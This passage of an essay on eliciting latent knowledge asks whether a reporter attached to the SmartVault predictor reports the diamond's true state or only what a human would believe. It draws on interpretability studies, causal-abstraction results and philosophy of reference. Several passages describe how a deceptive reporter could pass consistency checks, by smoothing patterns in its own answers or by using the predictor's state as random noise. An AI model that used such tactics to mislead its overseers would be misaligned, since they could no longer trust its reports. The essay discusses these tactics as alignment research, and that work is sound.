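But the renderer in this story already contains part of the translation, because it shows chairs and people as they are in the simulated world. The SmartVault's predictor also has a renderer, the stage that turns its state into footage, but this one shows only what the camera would record. If one candidate reports that the diamond is safe and another reports that a picture of it covers the lens, the rendered footage is the same for both. The owner could try deleting the picture from the state and rendering the scene again, but she would have to know which part of the state is the picture. Each candidate gives its own answer, so she can test only a candidate's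 whole dictionary, not its separate entries.

Christiano and colleagues also want more than the hope that people will know the right match when they see it. They want a description of how people would recognise it for any predictor. A team should be able to follow that description given enough time, even though in practice nobody would have enough.

One of their ideas is to compare a reporter's answers across many situations. They imagine a robber who will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that everything looks fine. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, that corrupts the camera. For plans with that feature, the predictor's estimate of the chance of tampering is 49 per cent. People can see the feature but don't know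 what it does, so their estimate is still 1 per cent.

For plans with this feature, the footage looks fine about half the time. A person who sees such footage thinks it about equally likely that the vault stopped the robber and that someone tampered with the camera. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 per cent of these cases and a successful defence in another 25 per cent, but both together in well under 1 per cent. If the two events were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6 per cent. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases, a successful defence in 1 per cent and both in about 0.5 per cent, as expected for unrelated events. The simulator can therefore be detected by how rarely it reports both events together, even if nobody knows what the memory trick does.

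A bad reporter could learn to pass this check by looking for such patterns in its own answers and smoothing them out. To do this, it would need to know in which direction people's forecasts are wrong. It could find out by running the full predictor many times, which would take a great deal of computation, but a much smaller model might do as well. If the person's model has size $N$ and the predictor has size $10^{12}N$, a model of size $2N$ could expose many of the person's errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this argument conclusive, but they suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would settle what is true. In practice, people also prefer simple explanations that have worked before, and they need that preference to choose between consistent explanations.

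Another test is whether the reporter's answers change when the predictor's state changes but the footage doesn't, as a translator's would and a plain human simulator's would not. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage, so its answers vary with the state without reporting anything in it.

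Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, though they found this approach rather vague. Suppose one neuron represents "the diamond is there at minute 10" and another "the diamond is there at minute 11", with a strong connection between them. That connection would explain why the translator's two answers usually agree, whereas a human simulator's answers agree because it looks for a consistent story each time. If researchers could trace such explanations, they could prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues have not yet defined "explanation" in this sense, so the test is still only a plan.

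### How much the translator may compute

The owner also has to rule out translators that, like the one for the hard disk, do all the predicting themselves. One test is to alter the supposed diamond feature and see how the forecast changes, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test fails if the translator is allowed to be any function.

*Causal abstraction* is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a series of steps with intermediate values. She then chooses an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into a new list of numbers, and assigns some of those numbers to each intermediate value. Next she runs the network on two inputs, copies the numbers for one value from the second run into the first, converts the result back into ordinary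 activity and lets the network finish. If the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap, that pair of inputs passes. The share of pairs that pass is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
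- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The hard disk satisfies the second assumption, that the activity identifies the input. An arbitrarily complicated map can then in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate values, and set the activity so that the rest of the network gives the required output. Sutter and colleagues show that this assumption almost surely holds for transformers before training, if one ignores the rounding of numbers. They describe the map whose existence they prove as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

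They therefore also trained maps of increasing complexity and tested them on held-out examples. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then uses it to pick one. With a reversible neural network as the alignment map, the match was perfect for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The map also worked for small trained models that had never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

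Complicated maps did not always succeed. Sutter and colleagues also used a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. When they tested an algorithm for this task that begins by copying the first item, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for every map, although other algorithms reached more than 80 per cent even in untrained networks. Further experiments suggest that the maps were too small, because the network's activity does seem to contain the first item's identity. In practice, then, whether a map finds a match depends on the limits placed on it, even where the theorem guarantees that one exists.

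Tight limits on the translator create the opposite problem, because they can exclude it even when the predictor has plainly worked out the answer. For example, the diamond might be there exactly when an odd number of the twenty on-off units are on. That rule fits in one sentence, yet no weighted sum of the units, compared with a threshold, gives the right answer for every state, and knowing any nineteen units leaves the answer completely open. Flipping a single unit also reverses the answer, so requiring similar answers for nearby states would exclude this translator too.

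Researchers have proposed each of these limits for reasons that seem sensible. One prize-winning proposal in the Alignment Research Center's competition required the reporter to be continuous. The Center illustrates the idea with a robber who covers the camera with a screen showing a moving picture of the vault. The robber does this a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden changes should therefore favour the translator. But this assumes that the predictor represents similar situations by similar states. If the predictor describes the vault in something like sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the state but describes a very different situation, so the translator's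 answer has to change suddenly.

Other proposals allowed the reporter to read only a few fixed parts of the state. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that keeps a list of claims in its own language. Where it stores a fact may depend on the order in which it detected things, so no fixed set of places will always contain the diamond's position. A limit on running time can also rule out the translator. If a question requires checking $10^{13}$ nodes, a reporter that checks a billion nodes a second needs almost three hours.

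With few limits, then, a translator exists trivially, and with strict limits it may not exist even though the predictor has the answer. Sutter and colleagues call their version of this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a point between the extremes. Researchers had already had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read one fact from a network's activity, and never settled how complex a probe may be. Some tried to control for how much a probe could memorise, and others measured how its accuracy grows with its complexity.

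The second approach suggests that it is better to ask how complicated a translator has to be for a given network, and how much training simplifies it, than to ask whether one exists. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with the mango task, their most complicated map matched a 410-million-parameter language model almost perfectly at every stage of training. Simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect match only later in training, and a linear map came close only for the fully trained model, improving roughly in step with the model's own performance. The most complicated map's success is no evidence that the model had learned anything, because that map would also have "found" the algorithm in a network of random numbers. The linear map's success is evidence of learning, because it appeared only when the model could do the task.

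## The case that some human questions have no answer to translate

However much a translator computes, it can't answer a question correctly if the question has no right answer. The questions about diamonds and marbles all had one, even where the state no longer contained it, but the question of which euros in a bank account came from someone's grandmother had none. Philosophers have given two separate reasons why a question might have no right answer. A better model of the world may show that the question rests on a false assumption, so that nothing in the model corresponds to it. Or the question may have many acceptable translations into the model, and no fact makes one of them correct.

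A translator has too few candidates if a concept has no counterpart, and too many if several counterparts fit equally well. These two problems are easy to confuse. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that supporters of rival theories partly talk past each other because their theories are "incommensurable". *Meta-Incommensurability* describes W. V. Quine's view that a sentence always has several translations as analogous to Kuhn's, although Quine's view concerns having too many candidates.

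### Simultaneity and electrons

Before Einstein, "Did the two alarms go off at the same moment?" seemed to have a yes-or-no answer wherever the alarms were. In special relativity, the answer depends on how the person measuring the times is moving. Suppose that vaults in two cities 6,000 kilometres apart sound their alarms at the same moment by clocks on the ground. A traveller flies along the line between the cities at speed $v$. By her clocks, the time between the alarms is

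$$\Delta t' = \frac{v\,\Delta x/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance between the cities and $c$ is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, she finds a gap of 15 milliseconds. Someone flying the other way finds the same gap with the alarms in the opposite order, and neither has made a mistake. A predictor that uses relativity has no quantity for "at the same moment" without further qualification.

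The old question fails only in a narrow range of cases, though. Light takes 20 milliseconds to travel between the cities, and if the alarms are further apart than that by the ground clocks, all travellers agree about which came first. Adding "by clocks on the ground" also makes the question answerable. In a vault ten metres across, travellers can disagree only about events less than 33 nanoseconds apart, which is a millionth of the time between frames on a camera that takes 30 frames a second. Because we can calculate exactly where the old meaning of "simultaneous" still works, it seems too strong to say that Einstein's theory changed the word's meaning so much that any comparison of the old and new theories is problematic, a view Friedman describes in *Simultaneity in Newtonian Mechanics and Special Relativity*.

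"Which electron is this?" is harder to repair. Quantum theory describes two electrons by a single function $\psi$ of both positions, and exchanging the electrons changes only its sign:

$$\psi(x_2, x_1) = -\psi(x_1, x_2).$$

Swapping two electrons only changes the sign of their wavefunction. Probabilities depend on the square of the wavefunction's size, so the swap makes no measurable difference. In quantum mechanics, "electron 1 here and electron 2 there" and the reverse are the same state.

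This affects how often each arrangement occurs. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states with the same energy, and heat has mixed them thoroughly. If they behaved like marbles, there would be four equally likely arrangements, two of which have one particle in each state, so the particles would be in different states half the time. Two helium-4 atoms are exactly alike and can share a state, so they have only three equally likely arrangements and are in different states a third of the time. Two electrons cannot share a state, so they are always in different ones. The measured behaviour of gases and metals fits the counts that treat exchanging identical particles as no change.

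The usual conclusion is that there is no fact about which electron is which. But there is such a fact in Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation in which every particle follows a definite path, and ordinary experiments cannot distinguish this interpretation from the standard theory. So whether we conclude that a question has no answer can depend on which of two equally accurate models we accept. In both models, diamonds and marbles differ from electrons because large objects follow paths that a good enough camera could record. There is a fact about whether someone swapped two identical marbles, even if nobody can tell afterwards.

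### Phlogiston and mass

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought left a fuel as it burned. They believed that a metal lost phlogiston when fire turned it to powder, and that charcoal could give it back. Phlogiston does not exist, so "How much phlogiston is in this log?" has no answer. But a chemist today can answer "Did the charcoal undo what the fire did to the metal?" The answer is yes, because the fire combined the metal with oxygen and the charcoal took the oxygen away.

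Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, uses phlogiston to illustrate a theorem about theories that replace each other. If an old theory succeeded in some domain and a later one succeeds there too, then under natural conditions the old theory contains expressions that were responsible for its success and that correspond, within that domain, to expressions of the new one. This supports the hope that a person's successful concepts have counterparts in a better predictor. However, the theorem covers only the expressions responsible for the old theory's success, and only the domain where it succeeded. A theft that fools everyone is outside the domain where the owner's picture of the vault has succeeded.

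Sometimes an old word has more than one counterpart. Relativity has two quantities that resemble Newton's mass. An object's rest mass $m_0$ is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass grows with its speed $v$:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

Newtonian physicists believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that an object's mass is the same for every observer. Only the first belief is true of relativistic mass, and only the second is true of rest mass.

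Hartry Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, argued that there is no fact about whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. On his account, the word partially refers to each. A sentence containing it is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

Under this rule, most everyday statements are still true or false. A one-gram diamond on a pedestal has a mass of one gram on both readings, because an object's rest mass and relativistic mass are equal when it is at rest. In an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion. But at 80 per cent of the speed of light, the diamond's relativistic mass is five-thirds of its rest mass, and "its mass has increased" is neither true nor false.

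Field's rule suggests a way to extend the existence test. Let $R$ be the set of acceptable readings of a question, and let $a_r(w)$ be the answer on reading $r$ in situation $w$. The question has a settled answer in $w$ if $R$ is not empty and $a_r(w)$ is the same for every $r$ in $R$. A translator then exists if situations with different settled answers always produce different states. Where the readings disagree, the translator has no correct answer to give. For the alarms, $R$ contains one reading for each way of moving. For "How much phlogiston is in this log?", $R$ is probably empty.

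### A diamond replaced atom by atom

Christiano and colleagues describe a borderline case in which a thief replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one with new ones over many years. They call this a non-central example of robbery, whereas a quick swap for a fake is a central one.

A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, so the thief must replace about 30 trillion every second to finish in ten years. Suppose he also builds a second diamond from the atoms he removes. If the owner's diamond is whatever has stayed on the pedestal without a break, it is still there, but if it is the original carbon, it is now in the thief's house. The two readings give the same answer after the first second and different answers after ten years, and no particular atom marks the change. By Field's rule, the question "Has he stolen the diamond?" has no settled answer.

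Other questions about the same events are still easy to answer. There is a diamond on the pedestal, and someone has been replacing its atoms. The chair from the 2021 report raises the same kind of doubt if someone replaces it one tiny piece at a time, but the claim that nothing has happened to it would still be false.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch. It may be unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but one can ask whether someone picked a given object from a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and where the seed came from. For an ordinary strawberry, the answers lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant.

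Ordinary questions about the vault have settled answers because the different readings of "the diamond" normally agree. If a thief takes the stone and leaves a glass copy, the original carbon is gone, the object that sat on the pedestal is gone, and what remains is not a diamond. On every acceptable reading, the diamond is no longer in the vault. The readings disagree only in very strange cases that someone has deliberately constructed.

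Christiano and colleagues add that if things are going well, nobody should have to wonder whether people are alive or healthy, so such ambiguity would already be a sign of trouble. I am less confident that borderline cases are rare in practice. If the SmartVault searches for plans after which "the diamond is safe" is not clearly false, it might find the slow thief's plan as readily as a picture that fools the camera.

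### Rabbits and rabbit stages

The other reason for doubting that a question has an answer concerns translation itself. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who meets speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on other occasions and finds that people agree to it when they see rabbits and reject it when they don't, so she translates it as "rabbit".

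Quine points out that "gavagai" might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. It might also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. People would say "Gavagai" on the same occasions whichever of these it meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some of its parts.

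The linguist needs to ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but first she must know which expression means "same". Changing her translation of that expression can compensate for changing her translation of "gavagai":

| Expression | One dictionary | Another dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | momentary stage of a rabbit |
| "is the same as" | is identical to | is a stage of the same rabbit as |
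| Answer for one rabbit seen at 7:05 and at 7:06 | yes | yes |

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor objected that such dictionaries would go wrong elsewhere in the language. If "rabbit" applied to attached parts, for example, a rabbit's ear would be both a rabbit and an ear. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, replied by working out the rival dictionaries in detail. If "rabbit" applies to momentary stages of rabbits, "the rabbit was running" is true when the present stage belongs to the same rabbit as an earlier stage that was running. A hutch with one rabbit contains infinitely many stages over a day, but we count one rabbit because we count stages of the same rabbit as one.

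The repairs do add complexity. The dictionary for stages needs a basic relation that links the stages of one rabbit, and the one for parts needs a further relation that links parts in different places. Some sentences, such as "John read *War and Peace* yesterday", aren't about any single moment, so Williams lets the truth of such descriptions depend on intervals of time as well.

Suppose a vault predictor makes a new record of the diamond for every frame and links the records of the same stone. We could say that it represents one lasting diamond, or a series of momentary ones with a relation between them. Translators built on these two descriptions would give the same answer to "Is this the same diamond as yesterday?" in every situation. Quine says that only "terms and reference are local to our conceptual scheme", whereas whole sentences about what is in view can match across languages.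 This kind of indeterminacy does not change the answers the owner needs.

A different ambiguity in the linguist's evidence would matter to her. Quine measures the meaning of "Gavagai" by what prompts people to agree to it, and he notes that a papier-mâché rabbit could do so. A dictionary based only on these responses cannot separate "there is a rabbit" from "there seems to be a rabbit". When the rabbit is fake, only the second is true, and someone could find this out by picking up the rabbit. A human simulator likewise confuses "there is a diamond" with "there seems to be a diamond".

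### Shuffled dictionaries

Around 1980, Hilary Putnam argued that reference is far looser than the rabbit example suggests. Start with the ordinary dictionary and shuffle the objects in the world by a rule $\pi$ that sends the diamond to the pedestal, the pedestal to the thief and the thief to the diamond. Let each name now refer to whatever $\pi$ makes of its old referent. Let "on" now stand for the relation, $\text{on}'$, that holds between $\pi(x)$ and $\pi(y)$ exactly when $x$ is on $y$. For the diamond $d$ and the pedestal $p$,

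$$\pi(d)\ \text{on}'\ \pi(p) \iff d\ \text{on}\ p.$$

"The diamond is on the pedestal" is now about the pedestal and the thief, but it is true in the same situations as before. If we adjust all other predicates the same way, every sentence built from them with words like "not", "and" and "some" is also true in the same situations. So no collection of true sentences, even a complete one, can single out the ordinary dictionary.

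One might reply that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis objected in 1984 that the assignment of words to things must actually fit the causes, whatever we say about them. Williams notes that an appeal to causes works less well against Quine's rabbit example, because rabbits, their stages and their parts are all found in the same places.

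Putnam's shuffling would not harm the vault's owner either, since a reporter with a shuffled dictionary gives the usual answers in every situation. The danger comes from a looser version of his argument. Logicians have proved that any consistent set of sentences is true on some interpretation, and training a reporter on people's answers amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes those answers true. If a predictor has 1,000 possible states and people have labelled 900 of them, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to label the other 100 yes or no.

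A reporter could go further and choose a new dictionary for each situation. It would predict what a person would say, then construct an interpretation of the current state that makes that answer true. Its answers would always be correct by its own dictionary, but they would be the same as the human simulator's. Faithfulness to a dictionary therefore means very little unless the dictionary stays the same across situations.

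But none of this shows that the owner's question lacks an answer. In each of the 100 unlabelled states, the diamond is either there or not (if the state settles it at all), so at most one of the $2^{100}$ reporters is right, though people lack the evidence to identify it. There may, however, be no fact about what the predictor itself represents, for example when a feature fits "the camera shows a diamond" and "the diamond is there" equally well and Davidson's principle of charity does not favor either reading.

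### An experiment with invented languages

The difference between missing evidence and a missing fact also matters in the one experiment that tests translation without a shared language. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) built a toy world of 32 scenes that vary in shape, colour, motion and number. The language model GPT-4o-mini played a speaker of an alien language whose vocabulary was in its instructions. Four words combined colour with motion, such as "ZUMU" for red and fast. Two meant even and odd, and no word referred to shape.

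A fixed program, which could see the scenes but not the vocabulary, had to work out what the six words meant. For each word it began with 32 candidate meanings and removed any that didn't fit what the speaker said. It then tested the remaining candidates by predicting whether the speaker would use the word in new scenes, choosing scenes where the candidates' predictions differed most.

Cordella and Cappelli ran most tests with a simulated speaker that followed the vocabulary perfectly. GPT-4o-mini gave identical results in ten repeat runs. When the program picked its test scenes at random, it accepted at least one wrong translation in 12 of 50 runs. When it chose the scenes and tested unresolved words a second time, it accepted no wrong translations. It also got more words right, averaging 4.72 out of six compared with 4.18.

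They then tested "ZUMU" with two candidate meanings, "red and fast" and "red triangle", that are either both true or both false on 24 of the 32 scenes. Two simpler learners that saw only those 24 scenes chose "red triangle" in all 50 runs. The full program could request the other eight scenes, and it ruled out "red triangle" every time. It settled on the right meaning in only 28 runs, however, and left the word unresolved in 22. When the eight scenes did not exist, the program reported both meanings as possible in 9 runs and gave no translation in 41.

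That last condition resembles Quine's problem, though Cordella and Cappelli claim to have captured only its extensional form, which concerns the things a word applies to. "ZUMU" had a correct translation, because they had written it into the vocabulary, but the program lacked the evidence to find it. The experiment does not test whether a word means rabbits or rabbit stages, since no scene could distinguish the two.

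The alien vocabulary was also made from human attributes, so it was only mildly strange. Two harder words lay outside the program's 32 candidates. One depended on the previous scene, and the other meant "odd triangle or even circle". The program left both untranslated in all 30 runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, another language model, proposed rules for the program to test, the program recovered these words 72 per cent of the time and accepted no wrong rule. When the speaker was unreliable, with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly adding or leaving out each word, the program accepted five wrong translations in 50 runs.

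The vault's owner could look for situations in which two readings disagree, as the program did. But the program always saw the scene correctly and had to find out what the word meant. The owner can inspect the predictor's state as often as she likes, yet she may not know what happened in the room in exactly the situations where the two readings disagree.

### Natural readings

If no available situation separates two readings, one could still prefer the more natural one, which was the core of Lewis's reply to Putnam. Some ways of grouping things follow real similarities, such as "made of carbon", while others are arbitrary, such as "a diamond before next Tuesday or a pedestal after it". Lewis held that a good interpretation fits how we use our words and, as far as it can, assigns them natural referents. That excludes Putnam's shuffled "on", which we can describe only by first describing the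 shuffle.

It does less to settle Quine's case. Stages of a rabbit are hardly arbitrary, though they take more apparatus to describe. Quine notes that a linguist who translates the word as "rabbit" assumes the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages. That is a fair guess about another human being, but there is less reason to make it about a network.

The most natural reading of a word can also conflict with what people mean by it. Suppose that in 1763 an owner keeps a lump of jade in the vault. Chemists discovered only a century later that people had been using "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose also that every piece the owner has seen is jadeite, and that the predictor foresees a plan that would turn his lump into nephrite. On the most natural reading of his past use, "jade" means jadeite, so the jade will be gone. But people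 went on calling both minerals jade after the discovery, and by that standard the jade will still be there.

Training methods that favour short reporters apply a version of Lewis's idea, replacing naturalness with simplicity in the predictor's terms. Which reporter they favour depends on which terms the predictor has. Let $D$ mean that the diamond is there, $C$ that the camera shows a diamond, and $T$ that the camera is wrong about the diamond. Any two of these determine the third.

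| What the predictor stores | How to answer "Is the diamond there?" | How to answer "Does the camera show a diamond?" |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ and $T$ | read $D$ | read $D$, and reverse it if $T$ |
| $C$ and $T$ | read $C$, and reverse it if $T$ | read $C$ |

The two predictors have the same information, and a translator exists for both. A preference for simple reporters selects the translator for the predictor that stores $D$ and $T$, but for the predictor that stores $C$ and $T$, it selects the reporter that gives the wrong answer whenever the camera image is misleading.

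Lewis could reply that naturalness belongs to the world, not to the predictor's vocabulary, so "the diamond is there" is the better reading in both cases. The owner would then need a measure of naturalness that doesn't come from the predictor. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents provide one that depends only on observations, but by that measure "the cameras show a diamond" is the more natural reading once a thief can fool every camera.

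## Does training a network to predict make it keep the facts people ask about?

The five views disagree on three points: what prediction forces a model to keep, whether separately trained models and people arrive at the same concepts, and what counts as a faithful answer. On the first point, the arguments so far have mostly considered extreme cases. The smallest perfect predictor discards which marble is in which box, while a transformer that still has the early frames in its window keeps everything they show. Networks trained in practice fall somewhere in between. Some researchers have tried to prove what any competent agent must contain, and others have looked inside trained networks.

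### What competence requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent whose choices stay good when its environment changes must have learned how the environment works. Their agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment, and gets a score that depends on that decision and on some of the environment's variables. The variables form a causal Bayes net, which also describes what happens when someone intervenes by forcing a variable to change. The agent knows which intervention has taken place, and it has to score close to the best possible after interventions on any variable and after random mixtures of them. For almost every environment of this kind, the agent's choices then determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence its score.

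The proof looks for the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose the agent guesses whether a lamp will be on, and the lamp is on with an unknown probability $x$ below one half, so the best guess is "off". Now the tester announces that she will switch the lamp on with probability $p$ and otherwise leave it alone. The best guess becomes "on" when

$$p + (1-p)\,x = \tfrac12.$$

If the agent changes its guess at $p = 0.375$, then $x$ must be 0.2.

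For a vault agent scored on forecasting footage, the theorem covers the diamond's presence, because it affects the footage whenever nothing blocks the lens. The theorem doesn't cover the arrangement of two identical marbles, because it affects no later frame. Richens and Everitt also exclude finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of a quantity but not its average. If the agent is only roughly optimal, weak causal links can be missing from the recovered net.

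If an agent met these conditions, the vault's owner could enter the footage into the recovered net and compute the probability that the diamond is there. But to meet them, the agent must respond well to news such as "someone has replaced the diamond with glass", so it and the tester must already share a way of referring to the diamond. Friedl and colleagues use the same notion of a capable agent in their proof, so they make the same assumption.

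Interventions on hidden variables are hard to arrange. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, used goals instead. Their agent acts step by step in an environment with a finite list of states. It sees the current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal may chain several sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the chain. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone yield an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, and the error is bounded:

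$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of attempts. Before trying the handle 20 times, the agent must commit to either "at most $k$ openings" or "more than $k$". The chance of at most five openings is 42 per cent, and the chance of at most six is 61 per cent. A good agent therefore chooses "more than $k$" up to $k = 5$ and "at most $k$" from $k = 6$. The switch at six out of 20 gives the estimate of 30 per cent.

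With $\delta = 0.1$ and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. For a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 51 is 0.007, almost seven times the transition's probability. So an agent can be competent in this sense and still have learned nothing about an event as rare as a clever theft. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

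In their theorem, the researchers write down the list of states. If they list arrangements of pixels, the method recovers how pixels change, and if they list arrangements of atoms, it recovers how atoms move. Neither result can be used to learn about diamonds unless someone already knows which arrangements count as a diamond.

### Hidden facts and untested distinctions

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about things it cannot see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that receive incomplete observations and choose partly at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent needs the right odds to choose between two such goals, though it may never find out whether it achieved the one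 it chose. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Training on footage is like this, because the loss depends only on what the camera shows.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, worked out what an agent must remember to do well on goals about observations. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a series of actions. Suppose its memory is in the same state after two different histories, and the event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ after one and at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ after the other. The agent has to bet the same way in both cases, so it does badly in at least one. If a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn bet expose such a merger with probability $q$, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible result is at least

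$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

The scratched marble example shows how weak this pressure can be. With a lamp that always reveals the scratch, $\gamma$ is almost one half, so an agent that has forgotten which marble went left falls short by about $q/2$. If one bet in a hundred uses the lamp, the shortfall is about half a per cent. If the scratch instead catches the light in only 1 recording out of 100, "no scratch" is the best bet whichever marble is on the left, so remembering never improves the agent's bets. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep distinctions its goals never test.

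Even exact transition probabilities leave some ordinary questions open. Suppose a diamond survives nine nights in ten with a guard and five in ten without one. After it survives a night with a guard, the owner asks whether it would have survived without her. The chance that it would have could be anywhere from 44 to 56 per cent, depending on how much the nights it would survive without a guard overlap with the nights it would survive with one. Nayebi proves that, in general, questions about what would have happened need more information than transition probabilities provide.

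### Hidden states and board positions

With all these theorems, one infers what an agent contains from its choices. Other researchers look for this content in a network's activity. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on several versions of one board game, gives the field's working definition of a world model, which is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever generates the data.

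*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on symbols from a hidden Markov model called Mess3. The model has three hidden states, so a perfect forecaster's probabilities for them can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points that can arise after different sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers recorded the network's final activity for all inputs at every position and found a linear map from this activity to a plane, where the points closely reproduced the predicted fractal.

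This is good evidence that the network keeps information about how likely each hidden state is, even though it never observes those probabilities. But the hidden state almost always affects the forecast of the next symbol, so we would expect training on prediction to preserve this information. In the later experiments on quantum-like processes, the networks also kept what they needed for the forecast.

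The board in Othello is a more familiar kind of hidden state. Players place discs on it and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line. The transformer in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) was trained only on lists of moves, but probes could recover the board from its activity. When researchers altered the represented board inside the network, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. So the network keeps the board and uses it to predict moves. Networks trained on championship games had very different internal representations from networks trained on computer-generated games, although the rules were the same.

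In Othello, a disc's colour determines which moves are legal, so tracking colour greatly helps a network predict legal moves. Neither Mess3 nor Othello tests whether a network keeps a fact that seldom affects its predictions.

### Orbits without forces

A network can also predict well without organising its knowledge around the quantities that scientists use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict their next positions. Its predictions were accurate, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further on a small set of examples labelled with the force on a planet at each point, but its force predictions were poor. When they searched for formulas that fitted these force predictions, they found nonsensical laws of gravity that changed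 with the slice of data they used. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, the failure persisted with a transformer as large as GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data, and the reason remains unclear.

The full strength of the force can't be worked out from the orbits alone. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so a heavy and a light planet can follow practically the same orbit even though the force on the heavy one is much greater. But the force always points towards the sun, and along a single orbit its strength falls with the square of the distance. The network's input contains the positions of both bodies, so a translator for the force's direction and relative strength exists. The experiment shows that the network hadn't put this information into a form it could use to learn about forces from a few examples, but the information may still have been there.

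In a more general test, Vafa and colleagues invent many rules that each assign 0 or 1 to every state of a system. For each rule, they train the network on a few examples and look at its answers for other inputs. A network that has organised its knowledge around Othello boards should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers to lists that lead to different boards. Instead, the networks tended to group inputs by which moves were legal next. Predicting a single move requires this grouping, but it merges different boards that allow the same moves.

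Probes can recover the Othello board from the network's internal state, and altering that representation changes the predicted moves, but the network doesn't rely on it when learning a new task. The vault's reporter also has to learn a new task from limited examples. If the predictor has grouped situations by what the camera will show next, a reporter trained on a few labelled nights is likely to group them the same way, even if the predictor's state contains the diamond's position.

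### Where the ball goes

The vault question is similar to one in developmental psychology. Infants of about five months expect an object to keep existing when they can't see it, which psychologists call object permanence. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested for this inside V-JEPA 2, a video model. Its encoder turns the visible patches of a video into lists of numbers called features, and its predictor estimates the features of the missing patches.

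They rendered clips of a ball rolling along a row and, from some point on, withheld the strip the ball was about to cross. They then made two full versions of each clip that differ only inside the strip. The ball rolls on in the first and vanishes in the second. A scene counts as "ball present" if the predictor's estimate for the ball's expected position is closer to the encoder's features for the first version. Each measurement covers 60 scenes and about a quarter of a second.

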